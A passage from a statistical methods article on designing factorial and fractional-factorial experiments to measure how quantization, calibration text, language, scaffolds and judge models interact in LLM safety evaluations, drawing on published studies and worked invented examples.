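| phi-2 | not listed | −55.5 pp |
| Average of listed builds | −33.5 pp | −39.2 pp |
| Average of the three shared models | −33.5 pp | −33.8 pp |

GPTQ seems about 6 pp worse than AWQ on average, but the two are practically equal without phi-2. The list excludes builds whose quality fell along with their safety, such as the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B, so neither average describes AWQ or GPTQ in general.

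### Model size

The two Llama models in that table are a reasonable test of size because they come from the same release. With AWQ, the refusal rate fell 39 percentage points more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion-parameter model. With GPTQ, it fell 47 points more. Agnihotri and colleagues also found much more damage in the smaller of two Qwen3 models.

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto report that Kharinaev and colleagues found that larger models behave more consistently across quantization methods than smaller ones. The comparison of Llama with Mistral above cannot support this, because the models are close in size, at 8 and 7 billion parameters. An expanded version of the Kharinaev study covers 66 quantized builds, but these come from only four models, which is a small number for separating the effect of size from other differences between them.

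Size does not remove the differences between model families. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou studied compression of the KV cache, where a model keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens. Servers often compress this cache while leaving the weights alone. In eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, the bit-width at which refusals began to collapse varied by four bits between families. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Xu and colleagues concluded that no bit-width is safe for every model.

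### Language

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto gave three models the same harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. The published percentages are consistent with 315 requests and three replies to each. The log-odds below are calculated from the published rates. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe replies changed as follows:

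| Language | 16-bit | 4-bit AWQ | Loss in percentage points | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 2.6 | 0.18 |
| Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 5.6 | 0.52 |
| Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 7.2 | 0.36 |

Quantization does more damage in Korean and Arabic than in English on both scales. The extra loss is 3.0 percentage points or 0.34 log-odds in Korean, and 4.6 percentage points or 0.18 log-odds in Arabic. Arabic is therefore worst affected in percentage points and Korean in log-odds, which shows the scale dependence described earlier in real data.

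The Korean interaction of 3.0 pp has a standard error of about 2.3 pp even if all the replies are independent, so this build alone is not enough to establish it. The other builds make it more convincing, because Korean and Arabic both lost more than English in all six builds (two 4-bit methods on each of three models). The average loss was 0.9 pp in English, 5.7 pp in Korean and 6.5 pp in Arabic. The largest loss was in Korean for both Gemma builds and in Arabic for both Qwen builds.

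Part of this loss may come from broken output rather than fewer refusals. Al Hakim and colleagues label irrelevant or nonsensical replies "invalid" and do not count them as safe. Gemma quantized with SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, produced only invalid text, so its share of safe replies was 0% in every language, and it scored as 100% harmful on two other tests. The researchers excluded this build, but a milder version of the same fault could affect the Korean and Arabic results if quantization damages a model's weaker languages first. Reporting unsafe and invalid replies separately would help to settle this. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, may also be less accurate in some of the languages.

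The study also compares *static* quantization, which fixes its scales in advance, with *dynamic* quantization, which sets some of them while the model runs. Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that dynamic methods are more stable, but bit-width could explain much of the apparent advantage. Both dynamic methods used 8 bits, while two of the three static methods used 4. The third, SmoothQuant, used 8 bits and was almost as stable as the dynamic methods on Llama and Qwen. Its failure on Gemma shows that the method matters too.

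Their proposed repair interacts with language even more strongly. It keeps the 60% of weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and quantizes the rest. In Llama, it raised the rate of safe replies above the original model's by 7.0 pp in English (to 90.3%), 50.9 pp in Korean (to 66.1%) and 57.2 pp in Arabic (to 89.1%). English had less room to improve, but the Korean and Arabic gains are also larger in log-odds. The size of these gains is puzzling, because keeping weights at 16 bits should bring the quantized model closer to the original, not raise its rate of safe replies 50 pp above the original's. Something besides the protection of safety weights may have changed.

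### Calibration data

*Q-resafe* tested two bit-widths, three kinds of example text and two models, so its results also show whether harmful text does more damage at 4 bits than at 8. For the three methods that received examples, the table shows how much harmful compliance rose when harmful examples replaced harmless ones.

| Model | Method | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AQLM | 58.2 pp | 58.9 pp |
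| Llama-2-7B | LLM-QAT | 50.3 pp | 54.3 pp |
| Llama-2-7B | QLoRA | 41.5 pp | 43.0 pp |
| Gemma-7B | AQLM | 30.1 pp | 30.1 pp |
| Gemma-7B | LLM-QAT | 31.7 pp | 32.2 pp |
| Gemma-7B | QLoRA | 21.8 pp | 21.9 pp |

The effect of harmful examples depended far more on the model than on bit-width. They raised Llama's rate by 19 to 29 percentage points more than Gemma's, depending on the method and bit-width, but the interaction between the examples and bit-width never exceeded 4 points. This makes sense if fine-tuning on the examples caused the damage, since a model that has learned from harmful answers will tend to give them even after its weights are rounded coarsely.

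There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. The harmful examples came from AdvBench, the same collection of requests that *Q-resafe* used to test the models, so the test may have favored models trained on them. The paper also reports two different figures for the 4-bit LLM-QAT build of Llama with harmful examples, 71.2% in the table and 83.7% in the text. With the higher figure, the interaction with bit-width would be 16.5 pp instead of 4.0.

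Twagirayezu and Mitra tested the effect of calibration text in GPTQ, a quantizer that does not train on it. They made 4-bit builds with 128 samples of Wikipedia text, and again with 128 medical exam questions. They measured accuracy on two medical exams, MedQA and MedMCQA, but did not repeat the refusal test.

| Model | MedQA, Wikipedia text | MedQA, exam questions | MedMCQA, Wikipedia text | MedMCQA, exam questions |
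|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 26.9% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| Med42-8B | 56.9% | 26.6% | 26.0% | 56.1% |

Calibrating on exam questions reduced both models' MedQA scores almost to the 25% expected from guessing, even though the questions came from MedQA's training set. On MedMCQA, Med42's score more than doubled while Llama's barely changed. Twagirayezu and Mitra suggest that medical calibration text harms models trained to follow instructions, but Qwen2.5-7B was also trained this way, and its MedQA score fell by less than 1% relative to the original.

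Swings this large probably reflect a change in how the models answer multiple-choice questions more than a change in medical knowledge. Med42 scored only 27.2% on MedMCQA at full precision, so calibration can hardly have restored knowledge lost to rounding. One set of samples is ordinary prose and the other is exam questions, so they differ in format as well as subject. A set of non-medical exam questions would have separated the effects of format and subject.

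Neither study shows how calibration text affects refusal in a quantizer that uses that text only to guide rounding, so a team studying GPTQ or AWQ will have to measure this interaction itself.

### Deployment scaffold

A developer can also change a model's measured safety without changing its weights, by running it in a *scaffold*, a program that manages calls to the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) crossed six models, four ways of running them, and four safety benchmarks. Each model answered directly, in a step-by-step loop with simple tools (ReAct), with a critic that reviewed its first answer (multi-agent), or through map-reduce. In map-reduce, the model divides a question into sub-questions, answers each without seeing the original, and then combines the answers. The experiment produced 62,808 records, of which Gringras analyzed 60,112.

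Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by an average of 7.3 pp across models and benchmarks (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), while ReAct and the critic each lowered it by only 0.8 pp. But the effect of map-reduce varied widely between some models. On the sycophancy benchmark, where a user presses for a particular opinion and the safe response is not to give in, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 pp worse with map-reduce and Llama 4 did 18.8 pp better. These two changes average +1.0 pp, which would suggest that map-reduce had little effect on either model.

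The effect may come less from dividing up the task than from losing the answer options. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the map-reduce program usually dropped the options when it wrote the sub-questions, so the model was answering a different kind of question. To examine this, Gringras ran a separate 2 × 2 experiment with five models, in which the scaffold passed the whole question to three copies of the model and combined their answers. Each cell has 1,100 answers.

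| | Direct | Whole-question scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 772 safe or correct | 772 safe or correct |
| Open-ended | 843 safe or correct | 837 safe or correct |

Changing the format raised the score by 6.2 pp on average, while the scaffold made almost no difference in either format, and the interaction was −0.5 pp. The result supports the idea that the missing options matter, but it cannot show what map-reduce would do if it kept the options, because the second scaffold never divided the question. The scoring method also changed with the format, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones. Gringras also acknowledges that each scaffold comes with its own internal prompts, so the results apply to the scaffold and its prompts together.

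Even this large, fully crossed study had empty cells. Gringras discarded all 2,000 of Gemini's sycophancy answers (500 questions in each of four configurations) because a different version of the model had produced them. Comparisons between scaffolds remain balanced, since each lost the same 500 questions. But Gemini's overall score is not directly comparable with other models' scores, because it leaves out sycophancy, which was by far the hardest benchmark, with only 33.8% safe answers in the direct condition.

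Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explains. The benchmark accounts for 15.1% and the scaffold for 0.5%. A scaffold can make 7 more answers in every 100 unsafe and still explain this little of the variance, because individual scores vary far more than the average effects do. Every answer is scored as safe or unsafe, and if about three-quarters are safe, the variance of a single score is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. The average effects of the four configurations (0, −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 pp) have a variance of only about 0.0009, which is roughly 0.5% of 0.19. Opposite effects on different models also cancel in the scaffold's 0.5%.

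The reliability coefficient estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far differences between models' overall safety scores reflect lasting differences between the models and would hold up on other benchmarks. Gringras obtained 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to show whether an overall score is nearly useless or quite good, and Gringras advises against using one to decide whether to release a model.

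### Which interactions recur

| Interaction | Studies | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model × quantization method | Kharinaev and colleagues; Kadadekar; Kaya | Recurs, sometimes with opposite signs |
| Model × bit-width, same method | Kharinaev and colleagues; Twagirayezu and Mitra; Xu and colleagues | Recurs, but Xu and colleagues compressed stored results, not weights |
| Model size × quantization | Kadadekar; Agnihotri and colleagues | Recurs in two families, with two sizes in each |
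| Model × temperature | Prasad and Pal; *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* | Recurs, though the first study saw it mainly in the stability of decisions |
| Quantization × temperature | Prasad and Pal | One study, which found little amplification |
| Language × quantization | Al Hakim and colleagues | One study, but consistent across six 4-bit builds |
| Calibration data × bit-width | *Q-resafe* | One study, with conflicting figures |
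| Calibration data × model | *Q-resafe*; Twagirayezu and Mitra | Two studies, only one of which measured safety |
| Scaffold × model | Gringras | One large study |

Models that appear in more than one study show that an interaction can recur without being predictable. With 4-bit AWQ, Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe replies fell by similar amounts in two studies, 3.6 pp for Kharinaev and colleagues and 2.6 pp in English for Al Hakim and colleagues. With 4-bit GPTQ, however, Al Hakim and colleagues found a loss of 4.6 pp in English, while Twagirayezu and Mitra found a small gain in refusals. Qwen2.5-7B quantized with GPTQ lost 0.1 pp for Kharinaev and colleagues and 6.6 pp for Al Hakim and colleagues. The studies used different builds, requests and scoring, so it is impossible to tell which of these was responsible.

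## Running a fraction of the combinations

With five two-level factors, a full factorial needs 32 cells. A *fractional factorial* design runs only a balanced selection of them, chosen so that the experimenter knows in advance which effects the data can't separate. Effects that share one estimate are called *aliases*. Aliasing does little harm if the unwanted effect is close to zero, but a large unwanted effect can reverse a conclusion.

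Using fewer cells does not by itself cost precision, because each main effect still compares half of all the replies with the other half.

### Half of the eight-cell example

In the invented three-factor example, A is bit-width, B is calibration data and C is language. Suppose the team can run only four of the eight cells and chooses those where the product ABC is +1.

| Cell | A | B | C | Rate |
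|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, generic text, English | + | − | − | 8% |
| 8-bit, safety dialogues, English | − | + | − | 4% |
| 8-bit, generic text, Korean | − | − | + | 12% |
| 4-bit, safety dialogues, Korean | + | + | + | 17% |

Every factor is at each of its levels twice, so the subset is balanced. The estimated effect of safety dialogues is

B = (4 + 17) / 2 − (8 + 12) / 2 = +0.5 pp.

With all eight cells it was −3.5 pp. The dialogues protect the model, but in this half they seem to make it slightly worse.

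This happens because multiplying the signs of A and C in each row gives −, +, −, +, which is also the column for B. The interaction between bit-width and language therefore contributes to every estimate of B, and the +0.5 is the sum of B (−3.5) and AC (+4). Similarly, the estimate for bit-width is A + BC = 4.5 pp and the one for language is C + AB = 8.5 pp. Collecting more replies in these four cells would only measure the same sums more precisely.

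The remaining four cells, where ABC is −1, have rates of 4%, 5%, 28% and 12%. In these cells the AC column has the opposite signs to the B column, so the estimate is B − AC, or −7.5 pp. Averaging +0.5 and −7.5 gives the true main effect of −3.5, and half their difference gives the interaction of 4. Adding a second set of runs with all the signs reversed is called a *fold-over*. *Generators and defining relationships* suggests a fold-over when a half-fraction gives one factor an effect in an unexpected direction, because either the factor or its alias could be the cause.

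In a fold-over, the difference between the averages of the two halves is the estimate of the three-way interaction ABC, here 10.25% − 12.25% = −2 pp. If the judge's provider updated the model between the two halves, any overall shift in strictness would bias that estimate. The main effect estimates would not change, since an equal shift in all four cells of a half cancels within that half.

### From generator to alias table

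To build a fraction, the experimenter writes out a full factorial for as many factors as the budget allows. Each leftover factor then gets a column made by multiplying some of the existing columns, following a rule called the *generator*. Pashley and Bind give an example with three factors, in which the third column is the product of the first two. The half above uses the same generator, C = AB.

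A column multiplied by itself is +1 in every row, which statisticians write as I. Multiplying both sides of C = AB by C therefore gives I = ABC, the *defining relation*. Multiplying any effect by this relation and deleting squared letters gives the effect's aliases. For B, this gives B × ABC = AB²C = AC. Doing this for every effect produces the alias table. Pashley and Bind show that the design's estimate of an effect equals, on average, the effect plus all its aliases, with a minus sign for any alias whose column is reversed.

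The *resolution* of a design is the number of letters in the shortest word of its defining relation, usually written in Roman numerals.

| Resolution | Main effects share estimates with | Two-factor interactions share estimates with |
|---|---|---|
| III | Two-factor interactions | Main effects |
| IV | Three-factor interactions | Each other |
| V | Four-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions |

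The table gives the lowest-order aliases that each resolution allows. The half of the eight-cell example has resolution III.

A better generator can raise the resolution without adding runs. *Statistical testing procedure for the interaction effects of several controllable factors* (Aoki and Miyakawa, 2007) compares two ways of fitting four factors into eight runs. The generator D = AC gives resolution III, while D = ABC gives resolution IV. With D = ABC, the two-factor interactions form three pairs (AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC), and an analyst can include at most one from each pair in the statistical model. If D is model size, the pairing of AC with BD means that the experiment cannot separate the effect of language on quantization damage from the effect of model size on the benefit of safety dialogues.

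SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure* recommends resolution V where resources allow and otherwise resolution IV, with further runs if an ambiguous pair of interactions turns out to matter. Resolution III handles many factors in few runs but gives no protection against interactions.

### Five factors in sixteen cells

In the full running example, D is model size (+ is the larger model) and E is the judge (+ is the second of two). Sixteen cells are enough for a full factorial in A, B, C and D. The generator E = ABCD determines which judge scores each cell. The defining relation is I = ABCDE, so the resolution is V. The 16 rates yield 16 estimates: the overall average, five main effects and all ten two-factor interactions.

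| Estimate | Alias | The alias in words |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-width (A) | BCDE | Interaction of the other four factors |
| Bit-width × calibration (AB) | CDE | Language × model size × judge |
| Bit-width × language (AC) | BDE | Calibration × model size × judge |
| Language × judge (CE) | ABD | Bit-width × calibration × model size |

A team that reports extra quantization damage in Korean from this design assumes that calibration data, model size and judge have no sizeable three-way interaction. That assumption is plausible, but the design can't test it. The design also saves less than it seems to, because it still needs all eight quantized builds and drops only some of the judging. Which factors are worth fractionating depends on the budget.

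### Five factors in eight cells

With eight cells, the team writes out a full factorial in A, B and C and uses two generators, D = AB and E = AC. This needs only four builds. Suppose model size and the judge have no effect, so the rates are the same as in the original eight-cell example.

| Bit-width | Calibration text | Language | Model (D = AB) | Judge (E = AC) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
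| 8 | Generic | English | Larger | Second | 4% |
| 4 | Generic | English | Smaller | First | 8% |
| 8 | Safety dialogues | English | Smaller | Second | 4% |
| 4 | Safety dialogues | English | Larger | First | 5% |
| 8 | Generic | Korean | Larger | First | 12% |
| 4 | Generic | Korean | Smaller | Second | 28% |
| 8 | Safety dialogues | Korean | Smaller | First | 12% |
| 4 | Safety dialogues | Korean | Larger | Second | 17% |

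The four cells with the larger model average 9.5% and those with the smaller model 13%. The second judge's cells average 13.25% and the first judge's 9.25%. The team would conclude that the larger model is 3.5 pp safer and that the second judge is 4 pp harsher, although neither factor has any effect. The −3.5 pp difference comes from the interaction between bit-width and calibration data, and the +4 pp difference comes from the interaction between bit-width and language.

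The two generators give the words ABD and ACE, and multiplying these gives a third, BCDE. Every effect therefore has three aliases. The table lists the aliases with two factors.

| Main effect | Two-factor aliases |
|---|---|
| Bit-width | Calibration × model size; language × judge |
| Calibration data | Bit-width × model size |
| Language | Bit-width × judge |
| Model size | Bit-width × calibration |
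| Judge | Bit-width × language |

Aliasing bit-width with language × judge is a particular problem because judges often differ in accuracy between languages. In this design, the second judge scores Korean replies only from 4-bit builds. If it missed enough harm in those replies to lower their measured harm rates by 6 pp, the estimated effect of 4-bit quantization would fall from 6.5 to 3.5 pp.

Folding over this design adds eight cells with every sign reversed. ABD and ACE have an odd number of letters, so their signs flip and they cancel when the halves are combined, leaving I = BCDE. The combined design has resolution IV, and the textbook chapter *Fractional factorial designs* gives its alias table. All five main effects are now free of two-factor interactions, and so are the four interactions that involve bit-width. Three ambiguous pairs remain:

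- calibration × language with model size × judge
- calibration × model size with language × judge
- calibration × judge with language × model size

Starting with eight cells and folding over therefore uses as many cells as the 16-cell design with E = ABCD and leaves more ambiguity, but the team can stop after the first eight cells if it has its answer. For a team that cares mainly about bit-width, resolution IV may even be better, because it aliases bit-width's two-factor interactions with four-factor interactions, while resolution V aliases them with three-factor ones.

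### A half-fraction of five training changes

Biswa Sengupta's *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* applies a resolution V design to language models. It tests five published improvements in a small model with about 51 million active parameters. The letters now have new meanings:

- E (experts) replaces most feed-forward layers with many small sub-networks, a few of which process each token.
- M (Muon) changes the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights.
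- H (hybrid) replaces six of the eight attention layers with a cheaper recurrent kind.
- S adds normalization of the model's internal signals.
- G adds a gate to the output of each attention layer, paid for by narrowing other layers.

Sengupta ran the 16 configurations in which the product GMSEH is +1. These are the five with one change, the ten with three and the one with all five. Sengupta trained each configuration twice, using different random seeds for the starting weights and the selection of training text. This made 32 training runs of about 300 million tokens each. The outcome was the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so negative contrasts are improvements. The table gives the main effects and the three largest interactions, averaged over both seeds.

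| Contrast | Alias | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| E | GMSH | −0.0983 |
| M | GSEH | −0.0506 |
| H | GMSE | −0.0365 |
| S | GMEH | −0.0194 |
| G | MSEH | +0.0018 |
| MH | GSE | +0.0122 |
| GM | SEH | +0.0116 |
| SE | GMH | −0.0111 |

The GM contrast could mean that the gate and Muon partly cancel each other's benefit, or it could equally come from a three-way interaction among normalization, experts and the hybrid layers. The two seeds gave +0.0108 and +0.0124, so the sum of the two effects is well established, but repeating the same runs can't separate them. That would require runs from the other half of the combinations.

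Sengupta concludes that the large gains mostly add up. The experiment measured loss and no safety behavior, so it does not show whether effects on refusals also add up. Some factors also combine several changes, as factors in safety studies do. For example, the expert models also have about three times as many parameters in total.

### Estimating noise with and without repeats

With one run per configuration, fitting a statistical model with all main effects and two-factor interactions uses all 16 results and leaves none for estimating noise. Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero and estimates noise from the spread of the smaller ones. Readers can follow the calculation using the published contrasts for the first seed.

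The median size of the 15 contrasts is 0.0094. Multiplying by 1.5 gives a first guess at their standard error, 0.0141. The method then discards contrasts more than 2.5 times as large as this guess, which removes E, M and H. The median of the remaining twelve is 0.0068, and multiplying by 1.5 again gives a revised estimate of 0.0102. A contrast from 16 single runs has half the standard deviation of one run, so the estimated run-to-run standard deviation is about 0.020.

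The repeated runs gave 0.0036, less than a fifth of that. Lenth's method had counted real interactions as noise. Only E, M and H stood out by its estimate, but when the noise was estimated from the repeated runs, normalization and six interactions did too. A safety team with one build per cell could dismiss real damage as chance in the same way.

Repeats help only if they include the variation that matters. Sengupta retrained the model each time. The equivalent for a quantized model is to build it again, perhaps with a different sample of calibration text.

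### More than two levels and missing cells

Generators of this kind work only when every factor has two levels. When some factors have more, or some combinations are impossible, experimenters often let a computer choose the subset. A *D-optimal* design is the set of runs that maximizes the determinant of XᵀX, where each row of X holds one run's values for all the effects in the model. A larger determinant means a smaller joint confidence region for the estimates. The search usually starts from a random subset and swaps runs in and out until no swap raises the determinant.

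In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) used this method on systems that look up documents before answering. They varied eight components with two to five options each, for a total of 30,720 combinations. Running them all would have cost roughly $600,000 in model fees, so they planned a D-optimal subset of 242. Their statistical model had 232 parameters (an intercept, 22 for main effects and 209 for two-factor interactions), ten fewer than the number of planned runs.

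Levy and colleagues completed 167 runs. Another 12 failed, and they dropped the remaining 63 because these used GraphRAG, a document-graph method that had shown no benefit in an earlier test. That test changed only this one component and measured only retrieval, not whether the answers were faithful to the documents. Even without GraphRAG, the model has 212 parameters, more than the number of runs, so they could no longer do the joint test of all the interactions, which they had planned as their main evidence on whether the components' effects add up.

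They tested the pairs separately instead. For faithfulness, the interaction between how the system rewrites a query and how it checks an answer stood out, explaining about 20% of the variance left after other terms. In a follow-up that ran all 20 combinations of those two components, the interaction explained 3.3%. The follow-up used only 43 questions and the two figures may not be fully comparable, but part of the original 20% may well have come from other interactions that the incomplete design could not separate from this one.

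Even one missing cell leaves a choice between imperfect estimates. Suppose the team in the eight-cell example loses its results for the 4-bit model with safety dialogues in English. Pashley and Bind describe two ways to estimate a main effect from the remaining cells. The first also drops the matching 8-bit cell and averages the three remaining simple effects of bit-width, which gives 8.3 pp. The second uses only the four cells in which calibration data and language have the same sign, which gives 4.5 pp. The true value is 6.5 pp. The second estimate is aliased only with the three-way interaction, while the first includes a third of each interaction that involves bit-width. Regression software makes this sort of choice automatically when it drops terms it can't estimate, and its usual output does not make the resulting aliases obvious.

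### Screening many factors

*Screening* designs are used only to find which of many factors deserve a closer look. Plackett–Burman designs, published in 1946, are a common choice. According to pyDOE's *Plackett-Burman Designs*, the number of runs is a multiple of four, and 12 runs can cover up to 11 factors, but main effects are heavily confounded with two-factor interactions. In the 12-run design, the estimate of each main effect includes plus or minus a third of every interaction between two other factors. An interaction of 4 pp would shift up to nine of these estimates by about 1.3 pp each.

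A medical trial called ENACT, described by Walwyn and colleagues, used a more cautious kind of screening. It tested six changes to the feedback that health staff receive from clinical audits, assigning 638 people to 32 of the 64 combinations. In this design, the estimates of main effects and two-factor interactions are separate from each other, and three-factor interactions share estimates only with other three-factor interactions. The researchers wanted to discard clearly ineffective changes before a real-world trial, so they did not need to explain every interaction.

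Another option is to choose the combinations at random. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, studied experiments in which each unit, such as a cell, receives each treatment at random. They proved that giving every treatment with probability one half is close to optimal if there are no interactions above some order. For language models, this method suits settings that can change with every request, such as prompt wording or temperature, but not quantization, where each new combination could require another build of the model.

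### Evidence for sparsity and hierarchy

Fractional designs usually assume that only a few effects matter (*effect sparsity*) and that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor ones (*effect hierarchy*). Engineers have noticed both patterns in past experiments, but neither has to hold in a new one.

Sengupta's results support hierarchy better than sparsity. The four largest contrasts are all main effects, although the gate's main effect is smaller than seven of the ten interactions. Ten of the 15 contrasts exceed the margin for chance, which weakens the case for sparsity.

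The published figures also allow a check on interactions among three or more changes, which Sengupta does not report. The unmodified model was outside the chosen half, but Sengupta ran it separately and found that adding the gate alone lowered its loss by 0.019. The first seed's main effects and two-factor interactions predict a rise of 0.0007. The gap of about 0.02 is nearly four times its standard error, so some higher-order interactions must exist. Sixteen of them contribute to the gap, so each could still be small.

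In Levy and colleagues' data on retrieval quality, only two of the 28 interactions remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but each explained 10 to 11% of the variance, compared with 16% for the largest main effect. Both involved the component with that main effect, the model that converts text into searchable vectors. These shares overlap because the design is unbalanced, so they give only a rough ranking.

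Larger fractions provide enough results to test the assumptions. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) ran half of the 1,024 combinations of ten factors in simulated auctions, twice each. Rawat then compared a model containing only main effects and two-factor interactions with a tree-based model that can fit more complicated patterns. If the tree-based model explained over 5 percentage points more of the variance, Rawat treated this as a sign that the simpler model had missed something. The 16-cell design for five factors has no results left over for this check.

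### Are safety interactions too large?

Hierarchy may not hold in safety studies of modified models, because several of the interactions in these models are large. The published rates from five 2 × 2 comparisons allow a test of this. All figures below are in percentage points and follow the contrast formula, so each interaction is half the difference between simple effects.

| Factors | Source | Main effects | Interaction |
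|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised replay, distillation (Mistral) | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | −54.1, −8.4 | +14.5 |
| Supervised replay, distillation (Llama) | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | −20.3, −16.6 | +16.8 |
| Model, quantization method | Kharinaev and colleagues | −11.7, −1.5 | −5.3 |
| Korean instead of English, 4-bit AWQ (Llama) | Al Hakim and colleagues | −69.6, −4.1 | −1.5 |
| Open-ended format, whole-question scaffold | Gringras | +6.2, −0.3 | −0.3 |

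In the first three rows, the interaction is larger than the smaller main effect, though only slightly in the second. A resolution III design that aliased such an interaction with a modest main effect could easily get the sign of that effect wrong. The comparisons are not a random sample, and researchers are more likely to highlight large interactions. Even so, the objection seems right about resolution III, which is a poor choice for finding the cause of a safety loss unless a fold-over is already planned.

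This argument is weaker against resolution V designs, which require only that three-factor interactions be small. Evidence on these interactions is scarce, but *Q-resafe* crossed bit-width, example text and model. The interaction between harmful examples and model was 10 to 14 pp, depending on the method, while the three-factor interaction was below 1 pp for all three methods. However, one method has two conflicting figures, and if the higher is correct, its three-factor interaction would be 4 pp. These results are encouraging but limited, because they come from one study of methods that fine-tune on the examples.

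Working in log-odds can also reduce the problem. In the four cells at the start of this section, safety dialogues seemed to raise harmful compliance by 0.5 pp. In log-odds, the same cells give an effect of −0.16, which has the correct sign, and all eight cells give −0.29. The interaction between bit-width and language is only 0.12 on this scale, less than half the size of the main effect it distorts. However, the example is invented, and changing the scale cannot remove a reversal like the one in the table's third row.

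### The case for changing one factor at a time

Some engineers defend an adaptive form of one-at-a-time testing. The experimenter changes one factor, keeps the change only if the result improves, and then tries the next factor. In *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer compared this approach with orthogonal arrays, a family of balanced designs that includes the fractions above. They simulated both on 66 outcomes from 27 published full factorial experiments and judged each by how much it improved the system, not by how efficiently it estimated effects. Frey's later talk, *Adaptive One Factor at a Time Experiments* (2008), reported that the adaptive approach has a good chance of exploiting two-factor interactions, especially large ones.

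The eight-cell example shows how this can happen. Suppose the team wants to find the most dangerous combination, so it keeps any change that raises harmful compliance. It starts with the 8-bit model, generic text and English, at 4%. Going to 4 bits raises the rate to 8%, so the team keeps that change. Adding safety dialogues lowers it to 5%, so the team undoes that one. Switching to Korean then gives 28%, the highest rate of the eight cells. The team has found the worst cell in four tests. Neither ordinary one-at-a-time testing nor the half-fraction with ABC = +1 includes that cell.

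The result of the search depends on the order of the tests and on chance. If the team had tried the safety dialogues first, it would have compared two cells that both have a true rate of 4%. With 300 requests per cell, the difference between them has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so whether the dialogues stayed would depend on chance. If they stayed, the search could move to the cell at 5%, then to the one at 17%, and never reach the one at 28%.

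More fundamentally, finding a bad combination does not explain it. In the successful search, 4 bits added 4 pp, safety dialogues subtracted 3 pp and Korean added 20 pp, each measured at different settings of the other factors. Someone repairing the model might conclude that Korean is by far the main problem, although it adds only 8 pp at 8 bits. Frey and colleagues' defense therefore holds for a team that wants a better configuration, or a worse one to study, but not for a team that wants to separate the causes.

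Adding up separate gains is also unreliable in practice. Levy and colleagues measured retrieval components one at a time, and the gains from the best three implied a 47% improvement. The pipeline that combined them improved by 17%, though other differences in that pipeline may explain some of the shortfall. For faithfulness, the same kind of prediction was close, at 28% against an actual 32%. Fisher, quoted by Walwyn and colleagues, also argued that varying the other conditions in a factorial gives a conclusion "a very much wider inductive basis" than holding them fixed.

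The statistician Cuthbert Daniel considered one-at-a-time experiments efficient when random error is small compared with the main effects, but warned that two-factor interactions can bias their estimates. He proposed adding a few runs to separate main effects from interactions. In the example, one extra cell would reveal the 28% rate that ordinary one-at-a-time testing misses. With five factors, though, checking every pair this way takes 16 cells: a baseline, five single changes and ten pairs. The resolution V design needs no more cells and uses all 16 for every estimate, while the augmented plan estimates each interaction from only four.

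## Blocking, pairing and assigning judges

Once a team has chosen its cells, it must decide which prompts each build answers, which judge labels each reply and in what order everything runs. These choices affect how many prompts the experiment needs, and a careless choice can confound factors that the design had separated.

### Comparing builds on the same prompts

Models comply with some harmful requests far more readily than others. If a team tests its 16-bit model on 400 requests and its 4-bit model on a different 400, one model may get requests that are harder to refuse. *Blocking* avoids this by comparing runs within groups that share a source of variation. In a safety test, a block is usually a prompt that every build answers, much as a block in a field trial is a patch of fairly uniform soil.

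With two builds, blocking amounts to pairing. If A and B are the two builds' results on the same prompt, the variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when the builds tend to fail on the same prompts and zero when they answer unrelated prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired standard error when two models answer the same questions.

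In this invented example, both models answer the same 400 harmful requests:

| | 4-bit model fulfils | 4-bit model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model fulfils | 50 | 10 |
| 16-bit model refuses | 28 | 312 |

The harmful-compliance rate rises from 15% (60 requests) to 19.5% (78 requests). If an analyst ignored the pairing, the 4.5 pp rise would have a standard error of 2.7 pp, and a rise or fall of that size would occur by chance about 9% of the time. For paired yes-or-no results, the variance of the difference is

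[b + c − (b − c)²/N] / N²,

where N is the number of prompts and b and c count the *discordant* prompts, those that only one of the models fulfils. With b = 10 and c = 28, the standard error is 1.5 pp. An unpaired study would need about three times as many prompts per model for the same precision.

McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the discordant prompts. If quantization does not change the overall rate, each of the 38 discordant prompts is equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 10 would then have a probability of 0.5%, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies a one-sided version, which detects only losses, to quantized models. A two-sided test suits safety better, because some of Kaya's 4-bit builds became safer.

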